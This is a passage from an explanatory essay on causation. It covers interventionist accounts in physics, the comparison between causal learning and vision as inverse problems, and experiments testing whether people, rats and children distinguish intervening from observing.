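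This asymmetry allows creatures that gather information and act on it to exist, and Ismael thinks that their causal concepts reflect it. Ismael places causes "partly inside, partly outside" the head. The routes by which one thing can change another are in the world, but only agents who see the world's large-scale features, and not its details, think in terms of such routes. In *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, Ismael (2023) adds that rising entropy gives causation an objective direction. On this account, a universe without agents would still contain the routes and their direction, but nobody would describe them as causes.

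Philosophers still disagree about the specifics. Some think the crucial assumption is that the early universe was random in its finer details, rather than that it had low entropy.

### Common causes in physics

Frisch challenges Russell more directly by arguing that physicists themselves rely on causal reasoning. In 2016, physicists announced that detectors in Washington State and Louisiana had picked up strongly correlated gravitational waves. From these two local signals, they inferred a common cause, the collision of two black holes. To derive the collision from the laws alone, they would have needed to know the exact state of the universe across a sphere many light-years wide.

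The laws also allow another explanation, in which a wave came in from all directions, converged on the place where the black holes supposedly collided, and spread out again. Physicists dismiss this because it would require distant parts of the universe to have been coordinated in advance for no reason. They are not surprised when distant places are coordinated after a collision, since the collision sends out waves in every direction.

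This difference can give causes a direction, as when a pebble drops into a pond. Physicists can describe the water in two mathematically equivalent ways. They can start with the water as it was before and add ripples that spread from the pebble, or start with the water as it is afterwards and work backwards using ripples that converge on the pebble. Frisch proposes treating the starting conditions as the independent outside inputs of a causal graph. The earlier state can play this role because the water at one bank was then unrelated to the water at the other, whereas by the later state matching ripples have reached both banks. So only the first description makes a proper causal model, much as only one order of Papineau's blood pressure equations had independent inputs.

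Price warns against a double standard. Without some prior assumption about causes, ripples that spread out in perfect step should seem just as improbable as ripples that converge that way. One answer is that the randomness of starting conditions is a basic fact about our universe. Hausman and Woodward instead think that starting conditions are uncorrelated because they have no common causes, but on their view randomness cannot also explain the direction of causation. Either way, the inference to the black holes uses causal reasoning, so Russell was wrong to think that physics has no use for it.

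The philosopher John Norton objects that causation must either place some restriction on every science or be an empty honorific, and that nobody has found such a restriction. For example, physicists cannot require causes to determine their effects if quantum events happen partly by chance. Woodward answers that a concept can be useful in some areas without applying everywhere.

### What causal reasoning needs from the world

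In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward look for general features of the world that allow causal reasoning to succeed in a given area. They list six in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* (2026), a short summary of the paper.

The first is that many variables are independent, or close enough for practical purposes. Coin tosses, for example, have nothing to do with share prices. This is partly because the forces between objects weaken with distance. On any scale much larger than an atom, only gravity and electromagnetism matter. But ordinary objects are electrically neutral, and the Earth's gravity is far stronger than the pull of one such object on another. Collisions also destroy correlations. Two gas molecules that have just bounced off each other have correlated velocities, but each soon hits other molecules and the correlation disappears.

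If every pair of variables stayed correlated no matter which other variables investigators held fixed, the causal Markov condition would allow only graphs that link every pair. With ten variables, there are over 3.6 million such graphs, one for each possible order. Randomized trials would not help, because even a coin toss would be correlated with the patients' health.

Causal reasoning also needs influences that come from outside a system. For a gas in equilibrium, one law relates pressure, volume and temperature, but which of them are causes depends on the outside influences. If the gas is in a rigid box surrounded by a large tank of warm water, the box fixes the volume and the water fixes the temperature, so these two determine the pressure. If the box instead has a movable lid with a weight on it, the weight fixes the pressure, and the volume becomes an effect.

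Such influences exist partly because distant objects usually have little effect, and they need to be independent only over the period of interest. Farming may eventually alter the climate, but a five-year study of how rainfall affects crops can ignore this. At the opposite extreme is superdeterminism, the hypothesis that hidden common causes link experimenters' choices to whatever they measure, in which case no apparent intervention would be a real one. This hypothesis is much stronger than determinism, which causes no particular problem for experiments.

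The third feature is a reliable connection between correlation and causation. When two variables are correlated, usually one causes the other or they have a common cause. One can imagine a world where variables were often correlated even though no intervention, on either of them or on anything else, would change both. Observational data would then be a poor guide to the effects of interventions. In our world, the connection holds partly because forces weaken with distance. Two planets orbiting a star both respond to its gravity, but the small local influences on one are independent of those on the other. Once the star's influence is held fixed, little correlation remains between their motions.

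Modularity is the fourth. When two springs are joined, heating one can change how it stretches without changing how the other stretches. Biologists often study a network of genes by disabling one gene at a time, which works only if the rest of the network keeps working much as before. Natural selection may explain why many living systems are modular, but the explanation for springs must be different. Weinberger and colleagues doubt that it would be useful to speak of "the" causal structure of a gene network if the whole network reorganized itself whenever any gene was disabled.

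The fifth feature is that laws can be separated from starting conditions. Altitude affects temperature, for example, and this relationship doesn't depend on where meteorologists put their weather stations. Suppose that 80% of days are warm in a valley and 20% on a nearby mountain:

| | Half of stations in the valley | 90% of stations in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a valley reading is warm | 80% | 80% |
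| Chance that a warm reading is from the valley | 80% | 97% |

Moving the stations changes the second row but not the first. With some further assumptions, computer programs can use this kind of difference to infer which of two variables is the cause. In tests on pairs whose causal direction was already known, they did much better than chance. Weinberger and colleagues do not offer a physical explanation for this feature, though they say that physicists assume it everywhere. Without it, we could not use a rule learned from one set of starting conditions to predict what would happen under another.

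Finally, large-scale patterns often do not depend on small-scale details. A gas behaves in much the same way across countless arrangements of its molecules. Physicists can show mathematically why many such details make no difference, and natural selection may favour living things that tolerate small variations. Total cholesterol lacks this feature, because its effect on the heart depends on the mixture of LDL and HDL. In a more extreme case, if a bulldozer's behaviour depended on the exact state of its quarks, nobody could predict what pulling a lever would do, and engineering would be impossible.

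Because none of these features requires an agent, a universe just like ours but without life could still have them, and interventionist claims about it could be true. The features depend on starting conditions as well as laws of nature. Woodward (2007), in *Causation With a Human Face*, had looked for alternatives to the common view that everyday causal claims are true because they are instances of causal laws in physics. Weinberger and colleagues do not try to say what would cause what in a world without these features. They doubt that such questions have definite answers, because people developed causal concepts to deal with this world.

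### The whole universe

An intervention comes from outside a system, but nothing is outside the universe. Pearl therefore argued that an account of causation based on interventions cannot apply to a model of everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Pearl's own do-operator doesn't formally require an outside variable. The operator replaces an equation in a model, and this can be done in a model of the universe too, though no physical process could intervene on the universe as a whole.

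Ismael finds a further difficulty in knowing what an intervention should replace. Laws for the whole universe determine which complete histories are possible, but they generally don't determine what would happen if something changed one part in a way those laws rule out. Laws for the separate parts and their interactions do, and physicists discover them by isolating the parts in laboratories. An interventionist can therefore say what made a particular star explode, but has no clear way to say what caused the universe.

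Gravity raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Nobody can switch it off, so it may be physically impossible to isolate a planet's motion from its usual causes. But a comet that struck the planet would be a soft intervention, because it would change the planet's path while gravity continued to act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions another option, which is to accept that there are causes in basic physics but explain them without interventions, and to keep the interventionist account for other sciences. This would avoid the difficulty, but one would then have to explain why both kinds of relation count as causation.

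### General relativity

Einstein's equations relate matter to the geometry of spacetime. People often say that matter curves spacetime, which sounds like a causal claim. An interventionist would have to read it as saying that if we changed the matter, the geometry would then change as a result. But describing how matter is distributed already requires facts about distances and volumes, which are part of the geometry, so it is unclear what changing the matter first would mean.

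Removing all the matter doesn't help, because the equations allow more than one empty spacetime and don't determine which would be left. They also constrain the universe as a whole, which may make it impossible to change one region by itself. Weinberger and colleagues conclude that such systems have no straightforward causal interpretation if enough of the usual features are missing. But this is no reason to remove causes from the theory of gravity entirely, since physicists used it to infer that colliding black holes had caused the signals in their detectors.

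### Entangled particles

In quantum mechanics, two entangled particles can give correlated results when physicists measure them far apart. A simple game shows why this is hard to explain. A source sends one particle to each of two laboratories. In each laboratory, a coin toss decides which of two measurements to make, and either measurement gives the answer "yes" or "no". If both coins land heads, the experimenters win if their answers differ. Otherwise, they win if their answers match.

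If each particle leaves the source with an answer prepared for each measurement, the experimenters can win at most 75% of the time. To win whenever at least one coin lands tails, they need all four prepared answers to be the same, but then they lose when both coins land heads. With entangled particles, they can win about 85% of the time.

One possible explanation is that something done in one laboratory influences the other faster than light. But neither experimenter can use the particles to change how often the other gets a "yes", so an exact balance of effects would have to hide this influence. Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens proved that every causal graph that reproduces these correlations and satisfies the causal Markov condition violates faithfulness. Another explanation is superdeterminism, on which the coin tosses and the particles are secretly connected. A serious drawback is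 that the same idea would cast doubt on every randomized trial.

Hausman and Woodward argue that an interventionist should treat the two results as a single event that happens in two places. Others give up the causal Markov condition for entangled particles, or redesign causal models to suit quantum mechanics. Nobody has found a solution that most experts accept. Interventions still make sense here, because physicists can control quantum systems and predict how they will respond, but the usual connection between correlation and causation fails. This rarely matters in daily life, because entangled particles soon interact with their surroundings, after which ordinary measurements no longer reveal the correlation.

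### One word for many relations

All three cases are difficult because each has only some of the features that usually occur together. Some philosophers think that causation itself is a mixture of different things. On the pluralist view that Peter Godfrey-Smith has explored and Cartwright defends, many different relations support intervention, and the word "cause" covers all of them. For example, we can raise the temperature of a house by intervening on the heater, which supplies energy, or on the insulation, which keeps energy in.

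Cartwright's complaint that interventionism is "monolithic" matters most when the intervention test and the other marks of causation give different answers, as they did for the stolen smoke-alarm battery. An example from biology suggests one reason to go by the intervention test in such cases. Some bacteria make the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. A protein normally blocks the genes for these enzymes, and a substance made from lactose stops the protein from blocking them. The lactose only removes an obstacle, but biologists still say it switches the genes on, and they can control the genes by adding it.

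Ismael doubts that one has to choose between physical processes that carry energy from place to place and the relationships that experimenters use to bring things about, often without knowing the processes underneath, since both are real. This seems right, but the two are not equally useful for every purpose. Weinberger and colleagues call interventionist claims "thin" because such claims contain little information about how a cause works. The claim that aspirin relieves headaches would still be true if researchers turned out to be wrong about the chemistry, but the claim that it does so by reducing prostaglandins would not. This is a good reason to give the intervention test priority when deciding whether something is a cause at all.

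Knowing that an intervention works is not a reason to stop asking why it works. Someone who knew only that insulation makes houses warmer might expect it to warm an unheated shed.

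## Is learning about causes like reconstructing a scene from an image?

If causes exist whether or not anyone uses them, learning about them may be a little like seeing. The brain works out where solid objects are from the flat pattern of light that reaches the eye, and a child who notices that some events occur together works out which of them cause which. Both tasks are inverse problems, which require working back from data to the structure that produced them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik helped make this comparison influential, but has since argued that it fails in an important respect.

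### Many scenes, one image

A round plate seen at an angle casts an elliptical image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Tilting the plate by 60° makes the image half as tall as it is wide, because cos 60° is ½. An oval plate with those proportions casts the same image when it directly faces the viewer. So does an oval plate 0.7 times as tall as it is wide, tilted by about 44°, as do countless other combinations of shape and tilt.

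*Ill-posed problems and regularization analysis in early vision* calls early vision "inverse optics". Classical optics predicts the image an object will produce, whereas vision has to recover the object's shape from the image. Most problems of this kind are ill-posed, a term that goes back to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. A well-posed problem has exactly one solution, and that solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Recovering the plate's shape from its image is ill-posed because more than one shape fits the image.

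Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, recognized the difficulty in the nineteenth century. According to *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004), he proposed that the visual system makes unconscious inferences, using built-in knowledge of scenes and how they produce images. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr treated seeing as a computation that turns images into a description of what is where. He urged researchers to establish what this computation must achieve before asking how brain cells carry it out.

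Poggio, Torre and Koch (1985), in *Computational vision and regularization theory*, described a mathematical method for such problems, called regularization. It adds a requirement that the image does not supply, such as that surfaces are usually smooth. In a simple version, one picks the surface with the lowest value of

mismatch with the image + λ × roughness,

where the number λ determines how much smoothness counts.

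Bayesian theories express such requirements as probabilities. Bayes's rule is

P(scene | image) = P(image | scene) × P(scene) / P(image).

P(scene), called the prior, is how probable the scene was before the image arrived. P(image | scene), called the likelihood, is how probable the image would be if the scene were there. P(image) is the same for every scene, so it doesn't affect which scene is most probable.

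Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of plates are round and the rest are ovals half as tall as they are wide. A round plate casts an image with those same proportions only when tilted about 60°, which happens 10% of the time. An oval plate does so only when it faces the viewer directly, which happens 20% of the time.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability given the image |
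|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted round plate | 90% | 10% | 9% | 82% |
| Upright oval plate | 10% | 20% | 2% | 18% |

The plate is probably round, even though an oval plate would be more likely to produce this image. If half of all plates were oval, there would be only a 33% chance that the plate in this image was round.

Someone who follows Bayes's rule will still mistake the occasional oval plate for a round one. Kersten and colleagues point out that even an ideal observer may therefore see illusions. When people judge whether a surface bulges outwards or inwards, they tend to assume that light comes from above, so light from below can mislead them.

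Experience can change such assumptions, but apparently only slowly. In *Maybe they are all circles*, Muller, Brenner and Smeets (2009) had ten people match the slant of a disc on a screen. If the disc was a circle, its outline indicated a slant 10° different from that given by comparing the two eyes' views, so people's answers revealed how much they relied on the outline. Overall, they did not rely on it significantly more when the disc spun in a way that showed it was round, or when circles surrounded it instead of ellipses. But Muller and colleagues cite a 2007 study by David Knill in which long exposure to ellipses weakened people's assumption that shapes are circular.

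Taya and Sato (2018), in *Orientation-specific learning of the prior assumption for 3D slant perception*, found something similar with trapezoids, which people usually see as slanting rectangles. After seeing many trapezoids that were visibly flat, participants relied less on shape to judge slant.

### Children's causal maps

By the 1990s, many developmental psychologists believed that children form theories about the world much as scientists do. According to Gopnik (2021), in *Causal Models and Cognitive Development*, these psychologists had no computational account of how children do this, whereas vision scientists were starting to explain seeing in computational terms. This made vision science an attractive model.

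Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004), in *A theory of causal learning in children*, proposed that children face a "causal inverse problem" and solve it in a similar way:

| | Seeing | Learning about causes |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to find | Where solid objects are | Which events affect which |
| Evidence | Flat images | Correlations and the results of actions |
| Assumptions | How objects produce images | How causes produce correlations, such as the causal Markov condition |
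| What happens when the assumptions are false | Visual illusions | Causal illusions |

They held that there are "causal facts, as objective as facts about objects, locations, and movements". Correlations are evidence of these facts but do not constitute them, just as an image on the retina is evidence of a plate but isn't the plate.

In their view, children build a causal map. An animal with a mental map of a maze can find its way from a new starting point, because the map doesn't depend on where the animal is. A child with a causal map can similarly work out what an action would do without having tried it, which an animal that learns only by trial and error can't do.

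Bayes's rule applies to causal graphs as it does to plates. In one of Gopnik and colleagues' examples, someone sleeps badly after parties where they drink wine. Either the wine keeps them awake or the excitement of the party does. Suppose they consider these equally probable, then go to a party and drink nothing. They then have a 20% chance of sleeping badly if wine is the cause and an 80% chance if the party is. One bad night raises the probability that the party is the cause from 50% to 80%, and a second bad night after another party without wine raises it to 94%.

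Even here the two tasks differ a little. In the calculation about the plate, we take for granted how plates produce images and work out only which plate is there, whereas the person who can't sleep is trying to find out what produces what.

### Gopnik's second thoughts

*Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (Gopnik, 2024) contrasts learning about causes with reconstructing a scene from an image. People who reconstruct a scene, or the structure of atoms from trails in a cloud chamber, assume that one particular structure exists regardless of who is looking for it. A "gods-eye view of the universe" would include that structure. But Gopnik argues that causal relations are just the relations that support an agent's interventions, and that they may not all belong to a single structure that is independent of agents.

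One reason is the causal pluralism that Godfrey-Smith has explored. On this view, very different relations can all support interventions, such as those between colliding billiard balls and those between desires and actions.

Gopnik also argues that people can both discover causal relations and create them. Engineers created the relation between pressing a car's pedal and the car speeding up. A stick on the forest floor may have no causal relation to fetching a toy until a toddler uses it as a tool. A teacher can cause a hundred people to arrive in room 100 at four by sending one email with the time and place of class. Scientists revise their beliefs to match the world, while engineers change the world to carry out their plans, but both end up with relations they can use to bring things about.

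Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, repeat the contrast, except that they write that causal relations support "effective interventions", where Gopnik had written "an agent's interventions". They also distinguish ideal interventions from deliberate actions, but still conclude that there may be no agent-independent causal structure comparable to the arrangement of objects in space.

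### Does this make causes depend on agents?

The interventionist definition alone cannot have changed Gopnik's mind, because the 2004 paper already used it to define the arrows in a causal graph. At the time, Gopnik and colleagues saw no conflict between this definition and the claim that causal facts are as objective as locations.

There is no conflict, because Woodward's interventions do not require an agent. Weinberger and colleagues say it makes perfect sense to talk about intervening on the mass of the up quark, one of the particles inside a proton, to see how the proton's mass would change. The conclusion that causes depend on agents requires a further argument, such as Price's about agents who live backwards.

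Causal relations could be of many kinds, as pluralists hold, and still not depend on the people who use them. Similarly, sundials, pendulums and caesium atoms have little in common physically, but whether each of them keeps time doesn't depend on who is reading it.

The gas pedal doesn't supply one either. Builders create spatial structure when they put up a house, but nobody infers that the house's shape depends on the viewer. Once a car exists, even people who had no part in designing it can discover what its pedal does. The engineers also relied on relations they didn't create, such as the one between how much fuel is burned and how much energy is released. It was presumably always true that pushing the stick against a toy would move the toy. The email is a better example, because it works only if students accept certain conventions. But a newcomer who didn't know the conventions could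 still learn what such emails do by watching what happens after the teacher sends one.

Gopnik's list of inverse problems also includes inferring people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour. If a God's-eye view would include beliefs and desires, it is hard to see why it would leave out what they cause people to do. A similar difficulty arises for vision, which Kersten and colleagues represent with Bayesian networks. The arrows run from objects and lighting to the image, and seeing means reasoning backwards along them. So anyone who thinks vision recovers a scene that exists independently of the viewer has already assumed that some causal relations exist independently too.

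Weinberger and colleagues compare causal reasoning to vision for a different purpose. The visual system usually judges shapes correctly from their shading because light tends to come from above and objects tend to be convex. Weinberger and colleagues think that general features of the world support causal reasoning in the same way.

Once someone has chosen a set of variables, finding the causal graph is an inverse problem with a right answer. Observational data may be consistent with several graphs, just as an image is consistent with several scenes, but that is because the evidence is limited.

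### Choosing the variables

People's purposes matter more in the choice of variables. Suppose a shop buys kettles for £20, adds a markup of £10 and sells them for £30. If we describe the shop by its wholesale and retail prices, the first causes the second, because raising the wholesale price by £1 raises the retail price by £1. If we describe it by its wholesale price and its markup, neither causes the other, because the shop adds £10 whatever it pays. Both descriptions are correct, and we can work out the figures for either one from the other.

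But they classify interventions differently. Suppose the government fixes the retail price at £30:

| | Wholesale price | Markup | Retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | £20 | £10 | £30 |
| The supplier charges £1 more | £21 | £10 | £31 |
| The supplier charges £1 more while the retail price is fixed | £21 | £9 | £30 |

In the first description, fixing the retail price is an ordinary intervention, which removes the arrow from the wholesale price to the retail price. In the second, fixing the retail price adds an arrow from the wholesale price to the markup, because the shop now has to absorb any increase in the wholesale price.

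*Green and grue causal variables* deals with this problem in general. Its title refers to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are, roughly, green up to a certain date and blue afterwards. Spirtes showed in 2007 that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one. The paper extends this result to linear equations in general. It also examines how far we could choose between the sets by preferring simpler systems, or variables that we can intervene on.

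A shopper deciding where to buy a kettle needs the retail price, while an accountant may care more about the markup. But differing purposes don't make every choice of variable equally good. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* argues, for example, that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause. An investigator who wants to prevent heart disease can't change that by preferring total cholesterol, because LDL and HDL would still have different effects.

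Woodward removed this relativity to variables from the definition of a contributing cause in 2008. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends it, and describes the goal of interventionism as pragmatic, namely to define concepts that help people reason about manipulating things. Even if this is right, being relative to variables is different from being relative to agents. Two people who choose the same variables should arrive at the same graph, just as two people who stand in the same place should see the same side of a house.

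In vision, too, a person's task determines which features of a scene are worth estimating accurately, as Kersten and colleagues explain. Someone picking up a cup needs to know its shape but can usually ignore the direction of the light, though the shape itself doesn't depend on the person.

### Does vision reconstruct a scene at all?

Some theories of perception also challenge the contrast by denying that seeing means reconstructing a scene. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), the American psychologist James Gibson objected to treating vision as a problem about a single still image. Animals move around, and Gibson thought the changing light that reaches them contains enough information to make inference unnecessary. According to Gibson, they perceive affordances, the actions their surroundings allow. For example, a low wall affords sitting to an adult but not to a toddler.

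Affordances are relative to an animal, but they are still facts. The wall is too high for the toddler to sit on whether or not the toddler realizes it. Affordances also resemble causal relations because they concern what would happen if the animal acted. So Gibson's theory makes seeing more like causal learning, without implying that either is a matter of opinion.

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued in 2001 that seeing is a skill. On their account, people who can see have a practical grasp of how the input to their eyes will change as they move, for example that the image of a plate grows as they approach it. They don't need a detailed picture of the scene in their heads, because they can always look again. In support, O'Regan and Noë cited experiments in which people fail to notice large changes to a photograph if a brief flicker hides the moment of change.

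If they are right, seeing itself depends on knowing what one's own actions will do, and the comparison with causal learning holds for a reason that Gopnik and colleagues did not have in mind in 2004. But looking again helps only if something is there to look at. Walking past a round plate changes its image differently from walking past an oval one because the plates themselves differ.

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman takes a more radical view, comparing objects in space to icons on a computer screen. A blue icon is useful for opening a file, but the file isn't blue. Hoffman supports this view with evolutionary models in which creatures that perceive only what matters for survival do better than creatures that perceive the world accurately. For example, suppose a creature needs a moderate amount of salt and can see only two colours. If the colours mean "less salt" and "more salt", the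 creature can't tell a healthy amount from a fatal one, but it can if they mean "good for me" and "bad for me".

If Hoffman is right, vision doesn't reveal an observer-independent scene that we could contrast with causes. But the salt example depends on the creature always needing the same amount of salt. A creature that needed a lot on some days and very little on others would do better if it could see how much there was. The example also assumes that there is a certain amount of salt and that eating too much is fatal, so it is an odd basis for doubting that perception tells us about such things.

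### One layout, many graphs

Gopnik's contrast still has some force, because spatial knowledge fits together more easily than causal knowledge. Two people on opposite sides of a room can combine their different views into one three-dimensional layout with a place for every object. Causal graphs can't always be combined this way. If one graph includes a kettle's wholesale price, markup and retail price, nobody can set all three independently, because the retail price is the sum of the other two. The same problem arises if a graph includes total cholesterol along with LDL and HDL, or thirst along with its underlying brain states.

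Gopnik may well be right that the world has no single causal graph in the way that a room has a single layout. This is a reason to doubt that causal structure is unified, but not that it is independent of agents, because each of the separate graphs is still right or wrong about what interventions would do.

Causal facts also differ in kind from facts about shape. A plate's shape depends on how the plate is now, whereas a pedal's effect is what would happen if somebody pressed it. Someone unsure of the plate's shape can walk round it without changing it, but to find out what an unfamiliar pedal does, they will usually have to press it or watch somebody else do so.

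## Do people and other animals distinguish doing from seeing?

A low barometer reading is a reason to expect a storm, unless someone has just pushed the needle down. Most adults understand this, perhaps because they know roughly how barometers work. To test whether people reason this way in general, psychologists have given them unfamiliar systems and compared what they conclude from seeing an event with what they conclude when someone deliberately causes it. Similar experiments on children and rats have had less clear results.

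### Rocketships and invented hormones

In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, Sloman and Lagnado (2002) told 78 students that every rocketship has two components, A and B, and that A causes B to operate. They asked roughly half of the students whether A would still operate if B were not operating, and 68% said yes. They asked the rest whether A would still operate if something prevented B from operating, and 89% said yes.

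The deletion rule predicts the second answer. Preventing B removes the arrow from A to B, so B's failure is no longer evidence about A. The first question doesn't specify why B is not operating. Someone who assumes an ordinary failure should suspect that A has failed too, but most of the students apparently imagined B being switched off from outside.

In a larger experiment, Sloman and Lagnado told students that A causes both B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D had occurred. Of those asked whether A would have occurred if B had not, 79% said yes. Other students read the same puzzle with "if A then B" in place of "A causes B", and only 36% said yes. In logic, "if A then B" and "not B" together imply "not A", so people seem to treat causal statements differently from "if" statements.

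People don't always distinguish doing from seeing. In one story, a beam of light splits in two, and either half can activate a robot. Only 55% of students said that the beam would still have been there if one half had not reached the robot. When the question mentioned a lead barrier blocking that half, 75% said so, although the groups were too small to rule out chance. Sloman and Lagnado later compared preventing an event with observing its absence more directly, in a 2005 study in which A usually causes B and B usually causes C. People were more likely to infer that A had happened if someone had prevented B than if B had been observed not to happen.

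These puzzles describe the causal relations in words. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, asked whether people can also predict the effects of interventions from data that contain no interventions. They gave 48 students a list showing whether each of 20 chimpanzees had raised or normal levels of three invented substances, sonin, pixin and xanthan. Eight animals had raised levels of all three, eight had normal levels of all three, and four had a mix. Half of the students were told that pixin was thought to cause both sonin and xanthan. The other half were told that sonin was thought to cause pixin, and pixin to cause xanthan.

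On either account, the data imply that 90% of animals with a raised level of a cause also have a raised level of its effect, compared with 10% of other animals. If sonin comes first in a chain, raising it should lead to raised xanthan in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of animals. If pixin is a common cause, a naturally raised sonin level is a sign of raised pixin, so xanthan should again be raised in 82% of animals with raised sonin. But when a doctor raises the sonin level, that level is not evidence about pixin, and xanthan should be raised in only 50% of animals, the overall rate.

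The students predicted how many of 20 new chimpanzees would have raised xanthan. The correct answers, to the nearest whole number, are in brackets:

| | Pixin causes both | Sonin causes pixin, pixin causes xanthan |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor finds raised sonin | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| A doctor finds normal sonin | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| A doctor raises sonin | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| A doctor lowers sonin | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

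The third row is hard to explain if people learn only which events go together. Both groups saw the same 20 animals, and neither saw a doctor change anything, yet the groups made very different predictions about what a doctor could achieve. Learning about actions separately, by trying them out, can't explain the difference either, because the students had no chance to try anything.

The average of 9.0 is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard deviation was almost 6, so many students must have given answers far from 10, and someone with no idea might also guess 10 out of 20. Waldmann and Hagmayer recognized a similar problem in an earlier experiment with five substances, where the average was 8.5 and the correct answer was again 10. They therefore ran two more experiments, varying how common the cause was and how strongly it acted, and found that people's predictions also depended on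 these.

Students did worst when the doctor lowered sonin. They expected too few animals to have raised xanthan. In the earlier experiment, where the doctor lowered histamine and the question was about sonin, students' predictions were also too low. Some of those students explained that lowering histamine from a normal level might push sonin below normal too. If so, they were solving a different problem from the one the experimenters had in mind.

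In all these studies, the experimenters supplied the causal graph. In *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) had adults work it out themselves, and found that people who could intervene on a causal chain identified it correctly more often than people who only watched. But the advantage seems to come largely from timing. People who act tend to assume that whatever changes next is an effect of what they did. This assumption is sensible in a laboratory where little else is changing, but it doesn't require them to understand that an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes.

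### Rats that press levers

Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour*, use an everyday example to explain how to test rats for the same ability. Wet windows suggest that it has rained, and therefore the washing on the line is wet. But someone who has just turned on a sprinkler near the windows has no reason to fetch the washing.

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, taught rats that a light came before a tone and, on other occasions, before sugar water. The light stood in for rain, the tone for wet windows and the sugar water for wet washing. The researchers then put a lever in the cage, and for some rats, pressing it produced the tone. Each time, the tone also sounded in a neighbouring cage, where the rat had not caused it. If rats treat the light as a common cause of both the tone and the sugar, those that only hear the tone should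 look for sugar, while those that produced it should not.

*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) gives the details. The first experiment began with 32 rats, but some failed to learn and the equipment failed for others, leaving 23. Rats that had produced the tone poked their noses into the feeder less often than rats that only heard it. The experimenters had also trained the rats with a noise that always came together with sugar, and whether a rat had produced this noise itself made no difference. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that the rats were making causal inferences, which existing theories of association could not explain.

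The second experiment is harder to interpret. Some of its 40 rats learned a chain instead, in which the tone came before the light and the light before the sugar. A rat that produces the tone in this chain should expect sugar as much as one that only hears it. But while the tone was playing, rats that had pressed the lever poked less overall, with no reliable difference between the two kinds of training. The predicted difference appeared only between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended. Sugar was due then for rats trained on the chain, but the others should have expected it during the tone.

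A simpler explanation is that a rat busy with a lever has less time for the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had considered and rejected this, partly because rats that produced the noise went to the feeder as often as rats that merely heard it. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated the experiments and recorded what the rats did with the lever during the sounds. In conditions where the rats pressed the lever more, they went to the feeder less.

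Dwyer and colleagues also failed to reproduce the most important part of the original result, the difference between kinds of training. In their experiments, producing the tone also reduced visits to the feeder after training in which the light was not a common cause. A 2008 study by Blaisdell's group had again found the difference, so the two laboratories disagree about the finding that would distinguish causal reasoning from the animals simply being busy producing the tone.

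Dwyer and Burgess admit that rats may be able to reason about causes even if the two activities compete. A person turning on a sprinkler at the front of the house can't fetch the washing from the back at the same moment, but may still understand that there is no need to. Dwyer and Burgess prefer the simpler explanation because of Morgan's Canon, a principle from 1894 that warns against attributing an animal's behaviour to a higher mental ability when a lower one would explain it.

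Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, found evidence against both explanations. They trained 20 rats with the light as a common cause and recorded their movements every tenth of a second. The rats that produced the tone visited the feeder less while the tone played. But they had visited the feeder more than the other rats in the ten seconds before they touched the lever, which neither explanation predicts. Pressing the lever also didn't keep them from the far side of the cage, so it is hard to see how it could have kept them from a feeder a few centimetres away.

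Bowers and Timberlake think that grabbing a lever is part of how a hungry rat hunts for food. The rat first noses around the feeder, then seizes anything the size of prey, and for a few seconds has little interest in the feeder. Rats whose lever did nothing showed the same pattern before and after touching it. If Bowers and Timberlake are right, rats that produce the tone differ from rats that only hear it mainly in what they were already doing. This explanation fits the new measurements well, but it doesn't by itself explain why Blaisdell and colleagues found no reduction for the noise.

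The original reasoning also has a difficulty, because a tone is evidence for a light only if one doesn't already know whether the light was on. A rat that can see that the light is off should not expect sugar on account of the tone, whoever produced it. In the second experiment, Blaisdell and colleagues removed the bulb before the test, so those rats could not see whether the light was off. They removed it because, in a pilot study, rats trained on the chain had responded reliably to the tone only once the bulb was gone. The pilot result is intriguing, but the rat experiments as a whole don't establish that rats distinguish doing from seeing.

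### Blickets and gears

Children too young to follow a puzzle about rocketships can still show what they think by choosing what to do. In 2001, Gopnik and colleagues showed preschool children a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are placed on it. In one version, block A set off the box by itself, block B did not, and the two together did. The children had therefore seen the box play with B on it, but when asked to stop the music, they tended to take away A.

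This task leaves little doubt about direction, since blocks obviously affect the box and not the reverse. Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, used a toy in which the direction was the question. It had a switch and two interlocking gears that began to turn at the same moment. An experimenter took one gear off, turned on the switch and let the child see what the other did, then repeated this with the gears exchanged. There were four possibilities:

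| How the toy works | Gear A alone | Gear B alone |
|---|---|---|
| A turns B | Spins | Stays still |
| B turns A | Stays still | Spins |
| Each turns by itself | Spins | Spins |
| Each needs the other | Stays still | Stays still |

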